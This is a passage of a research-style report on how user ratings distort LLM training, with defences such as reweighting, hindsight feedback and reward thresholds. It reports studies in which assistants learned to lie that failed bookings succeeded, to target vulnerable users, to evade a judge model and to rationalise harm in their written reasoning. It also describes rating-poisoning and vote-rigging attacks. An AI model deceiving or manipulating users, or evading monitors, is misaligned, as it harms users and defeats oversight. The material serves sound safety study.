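The production reports describe fairly mild problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same kind of training could produce serious harm. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the assistant held 160 conversations per scenario. The one sixteenth with the best feedback became good examples, and the one sixteenth with the worst became bad ones. They retrained the assistant on these examples and then repeated the process.

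| Setting | Weakness in the feedback | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Users want approval for habits such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Users can't see that a booking failed | To lie about it or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on a risky step | Users who take it have a good experience at first | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Users like agreement | To support even extreme views |

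The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it suggested the trip was a bad idea, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. Tests on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also produced more harmful behaviour.

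In these first tests, every user rewarded harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated those chats with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in them while advising everyone else properly. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a user profile, which described vulnerable users as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on this exact difference between the profiles.

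The selection method helps explain how so few users could have so much influence. Vulnerable users accounted for two percent of the 160 conversations, or about three, but only ten conversations became good examples. If these users gave the most enthusiastic feedback, they could supply nearly a third of those examples. A method that weighted every conversation equally might learn the pattern more slowly, but the highest-scoring assistant would still treat the two groups differently.

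One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in standard safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, probably because an assistant can behave well on ordinary safety questions and still behave badly with users who match a particular profile. It did improve the assistant's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without the safety data, training often left scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests unchanged, including for the assistant that targeted 2% of users.

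The other remedy used GPT-4o mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for the judge to detect. In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

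Williams and colleagues also let a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not included such reasoning. This could mislead a developer who checks the reasoning for bad intentions, especially since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### What simulated users can show

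A simulation can show that a training method will exploit a weakness in user feedback if the weakness exists, but not how common that weakness is among real users. The booking result is probably the most realistic of the four, because it depends on what users can see rather than on their personality. A real customer would probably rate the chat before discovering that there was no ticket. The advice setting is less convincing, and Williams and colleagues call its feedback unrealistic.

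Simulated users also talk differently from real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic. The simulated users also kept seeking a personal relationship with the model however it responded. These differences can grow as a conversation continues, so short simulations like those of Williams and colleagues may be safer to rely on than long ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains models to imitate users more faithfully, but it did not test whether assistants trained on its simulated users do well with real people. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and others that did involve real people. In that study, reinforcement learning taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

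*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users rewarded harm. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy-style chats (rank correlation with size −0.84) but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy-style one. Telling the model it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between size and harm. The link reversed only once they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to a clear warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and catering to a subtle wish for approval. Most standard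 safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful, but one for sycophancy strongly predicted harm in the advice setting.

Eshuijs and colleagues' training method also made it easier for models to stay safe. It compared five replies to the same message, so harmful replies could spread only if the model already wrote them fairly often. Williams and colleagues' method picked the extremes from a large pool, so one rare harmful reply could become a training example. Some safe replies also scored well with vulnerable users, for instance because they asked the user a question. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy-style chats as the smallest chat models, which suggests that safety training, and not just size, protected the larger chat models. All 11 models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave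 open whether the pattern holds for the most capable models or for real users.

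## How staff and users manipulate ratings

People can also raise ratings without improving the service, and the tricks they use are recorded in the log before any model trains on it. Support staff have the most to gain when their pay depends on their scores. Users may rate dishonestly for fun or to spread a false claim.

### Measured and unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that paying people for one part of a job can make them neglect the rest. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would stop teaching whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and writing. The paper also cites a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

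A simplified version of their model fits the grinder shop. Suppose a support worker puts effort $t_1$ into sounding friendly and $t_2$ into finding the fault. The shop pays a fixed wage $w$ plus a bonus of $a$ for each unit of the first and $b$ for each unit of the second. The worker is left with

$$w + a\,t_1 + b\,t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where $C$ is the personal cost of effort, which depends only on the total. Moving a unit of effort from diagnosis to friendliness therefore costs the worker nothing and changes their pay by $a - b$. If the shop's ratings capture only friendliness, $b$ is zero, and any bonus at all makes the worker put everything into friendliness. Without a bonus, the worker gains nothing by favouring either task and may as well divide the effort as the shop asks.

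Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well. Alternatively, the shop could split the job, paying a bonus to whoever answers delivery questions, where speed and accuracy are easy to check, and a fixed salary to whoever diagnoses faults.

The all-or-nothing result is extreme because many workers care whether the grinder works. Fay and Kozehgaran (2025), in *Learning from Service Experience Ratings*, model staff who do technical work out of concern for customers, while ratings capture only how pleasant the service was. In their model, ratings can be especially useful where technical quality matters most, since a little extra friendliness may satisfy a customer who is already getting competent work. Under other conditions, a business loses money by collecting ratings even if the survey is free. The model doesn't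 show how common either case is.

### Asking for top scores

Staff can also raise their scores without any extra work. The best-known account comes from Fred Reichheld, who invented the Net Promoter Score. Companies ask customers how likely they are to recommend the company, from 0 to 10, and subtract the percentage who answer 6 or less from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. *Net Promoter 3.0*, which Reichheld wrote with two co-authors for Harvard Business Review, describes staff who plead ("I'll lose my job if you don't rate me a 10") and companies that offer free oil changes for a 10. It partly blames companies that tied frontline staff's bonuses to the score. The article promotes a new measure to complement the score, but Reichheld had little reason to invent problems with his own score. It doesn't say how common these practices are.

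In Harvard Business Review's *Dangers of Linking Pay to Customer Feedback*, Reichheld's colleague Rob Markey describes a car salesman who pleaded for perfect scores. The salesman told Markey that he could lose his top-seller status, his access to the best cars and his bonus over a single answer below 10 on either of two questions. Bain's *10s Are Good* says such begging is usually a symptom of a badly designed system, not of a rogue employee.

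In a support log, staff's pleas for a high score appear just before the score. Suppose staff plead in 20% of chats, and pleading raises the chance of a top score from 40% to 60%. Keeping only the chats with top scores then raises the share that contain a plea to 27%, and a second round raises it to 36%. An assistant trained on these chats may annoy customers by falsely telling them that it will lose its job. The developer could delete the pleas before training, but the inflated scores would remain, so a mediocre answer that got a 10 out of pity would still count as excellent.

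### Choosing who gets the survey

Staff can also keep unhappy customers from answering. Markey reports a rumour that some Enterprise Rent-A-Car branches changed a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers so survey callers couldn't reach them. Enterprise treats this as grounds for dismissal. Markey also watched a shop clerk circle the survey invitation on only some customers' receipts, and implies that she chose the happy ones. Reichheld and his co-authors mention companies that never survey customers whose claims they have denied.

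Suppose two workers at the grinder shop each handle 100 chats, and everyone who gets a survey answers it. The first worker satisfies 80 customers, surveys all 100, and scores 80%. The second satisfies only 65 but withholds the survey from 30 of the 35 unhappy customers, so 65 of the 70 customers surveyed are satisfied and the worker scores 93%.

A simple rating filter handles this fairly well, because it keeps the 80 good chats from the first worker and the 65 from the second. But the second worker now ranks first, which misleads a developer who gives extra weight to the best-rated staff. A reward model is trained on only five of the second worker's 35 failures, so it has little chance to learn what they look like. If the log includes the survey invitations, an assistant that can send them may also learn to send them after "great, thank you" and not after a complaint.

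### Closing cases early and buying goodwill

Many call centres set targets for speed. ICMI's *Call Center Metrics That Can Hurt Service* warns that targets for call length can lead staff to rush through calls without solving the caller's problem. Gallup describes centres that schedule staff meetings at peak times, which sends their calls to another centre and makes that centre's figures look worse.

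Parking complaints in New York provide some of the clearest numbers on early closure. Researchers submitted 558 complaints about illegal parking over five days and checked the locations on traffic cameras. Streetsblog NYC's *Study Exposes NYPD's Systemic Failure to Enforce Safety-Related Parking Violations* (2024) reports that police closed nearly a third of the complaints in less than eight minutes and 32 seconds. In more than 52% of cases, the illegal parking was still going on when police closed the complaint. Gothamist's *NYPD routinely ignores parking permit abuse, NYC watchdog finds* (2024) reports on a separate investigation, in which a city watchdog found that police closed nearly a quarter of complaints about parking permits within 20 minutes. Neither investigation shows that the police were trying to improve a score, but both suggest that closing a complaint is a poor measure of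 whether the problem was solved.

In the grinder shop's log, an early closure would look like a short, tidy chat. The customer describes a fault, and the worker suggests leaving the grinder to dry overnight, then closes the case. A customer who rates the chat at that point hasn't tried the advice yet. If they return the next day and the shop stores the new conversation separately, the log will show two closed cases for one unsolved problem. A model that imitates these chats will learn to give a standard tip and end the conversation. CX Today's *Your WEM Strategy Isn’t Improving Engagement* points out that an automated agent rewarded for fast resolution could do the same.

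Refunds are harder to judge, because a refund is often the right response to a broken grinder. A refund becomes rating gaming when a worker gives away money that the shop doesn't owe in the hope of a good score. Even small payments seem to affect ratings. In *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) ran field experiments on eBay in which buyers got a rebate for leaving feedback. The rebate made buyers less likely to leave negative feedback after slow shipping. In the 2015 version, they report that larger rebates barely increased how often buyers left feedback, and they interpret the results as evidence that buyers return a favour. Low prices may have a similar effect. In the theoretical model in *Harvesting Ratings*, a seller of poor products can charge low prices to collect good ratings, and later customers can't tell whether those ratings reflect quality or a discount.

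Suppose 10% of the grinder shop's chats end with an unnecessary $10 credit. Customers give a thumbs-up to 90% of these chats and 60% of the others. One round of filtering raises the share of chats with a credit to 14%, and five rounds raise it to 46%. At 1,000 chats a week, the weekly cost of the credits would rise from $1,000 to about $4,600, because the filter selects chats by rating without counting that cost.

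### Rating inflation

Customers may also give high scores out of kindness, without any pleading or payment. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. Freelancers' average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces.

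Freelancers' work might have improved over those years. To estimate how much of the increase this could explain, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from the written comments in an early period, then applied it to later comments. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones. They estimate that more than half of the increase over six years was inflation, meaning that employers gave higher ratings without being more satisfied. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The true share would be larger if employers also began to write kinder comments. In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues write more cautiously that "much of" the increase was inflation.

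For a time, the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that freelancers and other employers wouldn't see. About 15% of employers said privately that they probably or definitely wouldn't hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who said "definitely not", 28% gave at least four stars publicly.

After ten months, the marketplace began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that mostly hid who had given which score. The private ratings started rising immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many gave higher ratings because they didn't want to harm a freelancer's prospects. This reluctance can keep pushing ratings up. Once most freelancers have five stars, a four-star rating does more damage, so employers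 become even more reluctant to give one.

If the grinder shop's ratings drifted in the same way, a filter that kept only five-star chats would keep a third of the oldest chats and 85% of the newest. It could make a kind of reply that users like up to three times as common among the old chats, but at most 1.2 times as common among the new ones. The filter would reject few recent chats, so they would make up most of the training set. It would also reject old four-star chats that might be better.

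Customers probably worry less about harming a chatbot. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings are more spread out in less personal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon. A shop's ratings may therefore fall when it replaces its staff with a chatbot, even if the service is just as good.

### Helpful users and trolls

Some users deliberately try to make a chatbot worse. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. The trolls used messages rather than ratings, but a company that trains on ratings has to deal with the same kind of user.

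Researchers at Meta studied how to learn from such a mixed group (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*). Crowdworkers examined messages that the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's chatbot. They judged 31% of the messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate.

Ju and colleagues simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe for their main experiments, then trained a small classifier on 200 of these labels, about ten per user. In most tests, half the users were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and labelled them all safe. The table shows how often the trained classifier was wrong.

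| Treatment of the labels | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove bad labels with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues looked for suspicious labels by training classifiers on part of the data and comparing their predictions with users' labels on the rest. Judging users by all their labels helped because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But no method improved on ordinary training when the trolls were gaslighters, probably in part because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult messages.

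Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Taking a user's other messages into account again made bad ones easier to find. However, the test didn't involve users' ratings, so it doesn't show that the method can detect dishonest ratings. Those could be harder to detect, because a user with unusual but sincere tastes would also disagree with most other users.

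A sincere rating can also reward harmful behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praised a model for replies that broke its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased to get what they asked for.

### One user's ratings

One user with an ordinary account may be able to change a model for everyone. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated this at MIT in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker could send messages and rate replies, but couldn't edit the replies or see the training system. The attacker used prompts that sometimes led the model to give a false or unsafe reply, and rated those replies highly. Hillel and colleagues then trained the model on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones, and tested it on questions without the attacker's prompts.

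The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. In some tests the model chose between a true and a false answer, or between safe and unsafe code, and in others it wrote its own answer.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen from two options | Written in an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to 65% | Little or no effect |
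| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | Little or no effect |
| Code with a security flaw | Rose to 53% | 60% of answers |

The model's results on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would probably miss the attack. Adding more ordinary ratings didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 ratings from the attacker and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

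The code result is the most worrying, because programmers ask for code in open questions and may not notice the flaw. The evidence for planting false facts is weaker. An attacker can influence a model's choice between two given answers much more easily than what it writes in response to an open question. When Hillel and colleagues raised the attacker's share to 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false claims still appeared in only 16% of open answers. A second training method gave much lower figures, 11% for the two-option questions and 5% for open ones.

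Both methods trained the model directly on the ratings. Mixing in other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta have done, would probably make false claims harder to plant. Hillel and colleagues also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

### Why rare ratings give small groups power

Suppose an assistant writes $N$ replies, genuine users rate a share $r$ of them, and a coordinated group adds $m$ ratings. The group's share of all ratings is

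$$\frac{m}{m + rN}$$

If an assistant writes a million replies a week and genuine users rate 0.1% of them, those users supply 1,000 ratings. Fifty people who each rate 20 replies that week can supply half of all the ratings, even though they account for only about 0.1% of the replies.

The group has even more power over a narrow topic. If 5,000 of the replies concern one brand of grinder, genuine users rate about five of them, so twenty ratings from the group would make up 80% of the total. If genuine users rated 10% of replies, they would give 500 ratings, and the group's twenty would make up about 4%.

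Public chatbot rankings have a related weakness. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena and found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. The attacker doesn't need to vote on that model, because votes between other models can also shift its position. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that changing a simulated ranking would take roughly a thousand votes if the site had no adequate defences. Its researchers then worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to add some. Both attacks would change a model's ranking but not its behaviour.

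### Manipulation of commercial assistants

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a group changing a commercial assistant through coordinated ratings. Han and colleagues remark that feedback is occasionally adversarial, but they don't document a campaign. Outsiders have little way to check. An essay that Schneier (2023) quotes in *On the Poisoning of LLMs* argued that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether someone had manipulated ChatGPT's training, because the company didn't explain how it vetted its data. The company itself would also have trouble noticing a careful campaign, since each rating could look ordinary.

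Some people have a motive to manipulate ratings. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that wants to feed misleading material to future models. Gamblers could manipulate ratings for profit. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a betting market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, where Arena's ranking decides the winner.

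People who want to influence an assistant's answers may find it easier to post text online than to manipulate ratings. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which as few as 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could get AI agents to repeat spam. The text takes effect when an agent reads it, whereas a dishonest rating has no effect until the company uses it in training.

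## Ways to use user feedback with less distortion

Many of the repairs described so far fixed a single fault after someone noticed it, as when Meta cleaned stock phrases out of its training data or Cursor began to penalise invalid tool calls. Williams and colleagues tried broader defences, such as adding safety data or having a judge model remove harmful conversations, but their assistants were still harmful. A developer can also change which feedback it collects and how it uses that feedback. This is worthwhile only if users notice things about a reply that another model would miss.

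### Whether users' complaints add anything

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this with complaints from two collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. For example, a user who has asked for a plot might write "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to the original requests, with or without seeing the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 replies of one kind or the other. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer, harder requests from WildBench.

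| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, complaint unseen | MT-Bench, complaint seen | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. The training examples do encourage guessing. For example, the new reply has a labelled axis, but the model sees only the original request, which didn't mention labels.

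The researchers also tried making praised replies more probable and criticised ones less probable, without using the content of the complaints. This lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the chats, but helped Mistral, whose score started much lower. Praise may be a poor guide partly because the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised models for breaking safety rules.

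In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than such tests suggest, because the models that grade the replies overlook the improvements. They created 2,000 flawed replies by planting errors in good replies to 500 hard questions, for instance by reversing a condition in code. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the flawed replies, with or without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real chats.

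| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases where the reply written with feedback fixed the problem and the other reply didn't. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two without seeing the feedback and often preferred the reply that didn't fix the problem or rated them equal.

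The results for planted errors are fairly convincing, but those for real complaints are weaker. An automatic judge counted a problem as fixed if the new reply did what the complaint asked, even if the user was mistaken, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The judge also agreed poorly with humans on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on planted errors. The experiment only tested revising replies, so it doesn't show that training on complaints works. Biased marking could explain part of the decline on WildBench, but even a perfect judge wouldn't stop a model from learning to guess.

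Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a filter that might reduce the guessing. They kept a complaint only if it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the filter should drop that complaint, because not everyone who asks for pasta wants it vegan. Only 48% of the real complaints passed.

Detailed feedback helps models fix more errors. In a smaller test with planted errors, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of errors fixed by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. A full explanation raised it by 9.3 and 31.6 points. A thumbs-down is therefore useful, but by this measure a sentence about what went wrong is about three times as useful.

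### Turning users' words into training data

Users who never click a rating may still write what they think. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) used a language model to search a million chats for five kinds of message: praise, rephrased requests, requests for missing information, complaints that correct an error, and complaints that only point one out. The model found about 174,000 such messages, with roughly 15 negative ones for every piece of praise. The search was cheap but inaccurate. In a hand-labelled sample, only 43% of the passages the model flagged matched the annotator's labels, and it missed 42% of those the annotator had found. However, it never mistook praise for a complaint.

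The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 8,448 praised replies. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the trained model beat the original 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats achieved 75%, so selecting for praise added little. Adding criticised replies as examples to avoid raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extracts written preferences from chats instead of good-or-bad verdicts. GPT-4 looks for signs of dissatisfaction in a chat and summarises what the user seems to want, such as concise and direct answers. It then writes a new reply, following that summary and a reminder to be safe. The model is trained to prefer the new reply to the one that drew the complaint. The WildChat dataset yielded 20,281 such pairs of replies.

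The user never sees the new reply, so it is only GPT-4's guess at what would have satisfied them. It is also hard to separate the users' contribution from that of GPT-4's writing. Shi and colleagues compared WildFeedback with pairs of replies that GPT-4 had both written and judged, based on a different set of requests. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, the small model Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9% with WildFeedback and to 32.5% with the comparison data. For Qwen 2, the comparison data did slightly better, at 40.6% against 39.4%. When each model wrote its own training replies, WildFeedback led for all three models tested, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. These results suggest that users' preferences helped modestly.

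*WildReward* uses follow-up messages to train a reward model. A language model sorts each message into one of five levels: outright rejection, correction of an error, no clear verdict, engaged follow-up, or explicit satisfaction. When unsure, it chooses "no clear verdict". The researchers moved 12,310 of these unclear cases to a positive level because the user had praised a nearby reply on the same topic, and discarded the rest. This left 186,000 examples at four levels, numbered 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that a reply's level $y$ exceeds each of the first three, and its score is

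$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

A reply with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10% scores 2.6.

Some users complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers had a language model check the complaints for this, and it corrected 572 labels, only about 0.3% of the data. On test pairs where refusing was right, the 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without the check. But on harmless requests where helping was right, its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 97.0% without the check. The correction seems to have made the reward model score refusals higher in general, so a developer who uses it should also test for needless refusals.

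WildReward provides some of the better evidence that users' words can improve training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own replies, using the reward model to pick the best and worst of eight. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model. Scores also rose on school mathematics problems, which have fixed answers, so a judge's taste can't explain that gain. The labels may suit a support tool less well, because if a customer asks "but how do I get the lid off?", WildReward might count this as engagement when it could mean that the first reply was unclear.

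### Comparing like with like

Extracting more from users' words doesn't correct for easy cases. In the earlier example, 95% of the grinder shop's delivery chats got a thumbs-up but only 60% of its warranty chats, so a rating filter favoured deliveries. The shop can instead take the same number of liked chats from each topic, say 500. For a reward model, it can subtract the topic's average from each rating:

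$$\text{adjusted rating}_i = a_i - \bar a_{d(i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, and $\bar a_{d(i)}$ is the average for chats of the same type. A thumbs-up then counts for 0.05 in a delivery chat and 0.40 in a warranty chat.

Nie and colleagues sampled Meta's conversations so that the mix of topics, languages and conversation lengths matched either real traffic or a chosen target. They also discarded pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis. This stops a reward model from learning that longer replies are better merely because good replies tend to be long. These methods need a reliable way to sort conversations into groups and enough ratings in each group. They don't correct users' preference for pleasing but wrong replies within a group.

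### Reweighting for who rates

If unhappy customers rate more often on some topics than others, the overall average will be misleading. One correction is to calculate the positive share for each topic, then weight it by the topic's share of all chats:

$$\hat s = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{y_c}{m_c}$$

Ratings can be reweighted by topic, by averaging each topic's thumbs-up rate in proportion to its share of all chats. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this at Cisco with simulated ratings on real model replies. GPT-4 judged 62.5% of the replies good, and the simulated users were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one. The estimated share of good replies was 26% from the raw ratings and only 38% after reweighting. Reweighting corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy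 users within a topic being more likely to rate.

To correct for that, the developer needs the ratio $k$ between the rating rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users. If $p$ is the positive share of ratings and $s$ the true share of satisfied users, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that $k$ is typically about 2.5 and let it vary between topics. Their estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 simulations, the interval always contained the true value, but it was usually about 40 percentage points wide.

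The result depends on the assumption being roughly right, as it was for these simulated users. When the simulated users instead rated good and bad replies equally often, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by only 2.5. The correction's error would be larger still for the grinder shop, whose satisfied customers were five times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. With the right value of $k$, 0.2, the formula gives the correct figure of 80%, but with $k = 2.5$ it gives 98%, which is further from the truth than the raw 95%.

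Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get the necessary facts from their existing feedback, but operators can't work out $k$ from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down alone. The shop would have to survey a random sample of customers and follow up with those who don't answer, which costs money and tries customers' patience. Even then, the survey would measure only how satisfied customers are, including those who are pleased with a wrong answer.

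### Asking after the outcome

Customers can often recognise a wrong answer once they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback given either right after the chat or once the outcome was known. A language model played customers who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but couldn't see the products' details. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the value of customers' purchases fell. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With feedback given once the outcome was known, satisfaction and value both rose.

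The difference can be written as two averages. Let $U(s)$ be how well a purchase turns out if the facts about the product are $s$:

$$\text{immediate} = E_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

The first uses $b$, what the customer believes after reading reply $y$, so an assistant can raise it by making a false claim. The second uses $P$, the best available account of the facts, which the assistant's claims don't change.

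Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Each participant's decision scored −1 if the product lacked the feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
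|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest assistant. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the assistants' replies were written in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over to real shops. The training also relied on simulated outcomes, which are easy to produce when a table lists every product's features but much harder when the question is whether a repair will last.

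The grinder shop could instead ask real customers for ratings a few days after the new lid was due. OpenAI has similarly promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily. But fewer people may answer, and the shop would have to wait before training on the results, so it couldn't use a cycle as short as Cursor's five hours. Late ratings also depend more on luck, as with the screwdriver advice, so the shop should average them over similar replies. They still miss faults that take years to appear or harm only other people.

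### A minimum standard for helpfulness

Companies usually add ratings to other scores, as Meta did with heart reactions. With a sum, a reply can make up for being unhelpful by being popular enough. One way to apply Han and colleagues' untested idea, which was to use hearts only where a reply is already helpful, is to set a minimum helpfulness $h_{\min}$ and define the reward, for a helpfulness score $h$ and a predicted rating $u$ between 0 and 1, as

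$$r = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h < h_{\min} \\ h_{\min} + u & \text{if } h \ge h_{\min} \end{cases}$$

Any reply that meets the minimum then beats any reply that doesn't, however popular the latter is. Here is an invented example with a minimum of 0.7:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted rating | Average of the two | Reward with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but curt fix | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
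| Correct and warm fix | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| Quick tip and a cheerful goodbye | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The goodbye scores highest under the average. The minimum rules it out, and the warmer of the two fixes then wins because of its higher ratings. A weighted sum would also favour the warmer fix if the weight on ratings were between about 0.33 and 0.43, but the developer would have to find that range, and it could change as training produced more popular goodbyes.

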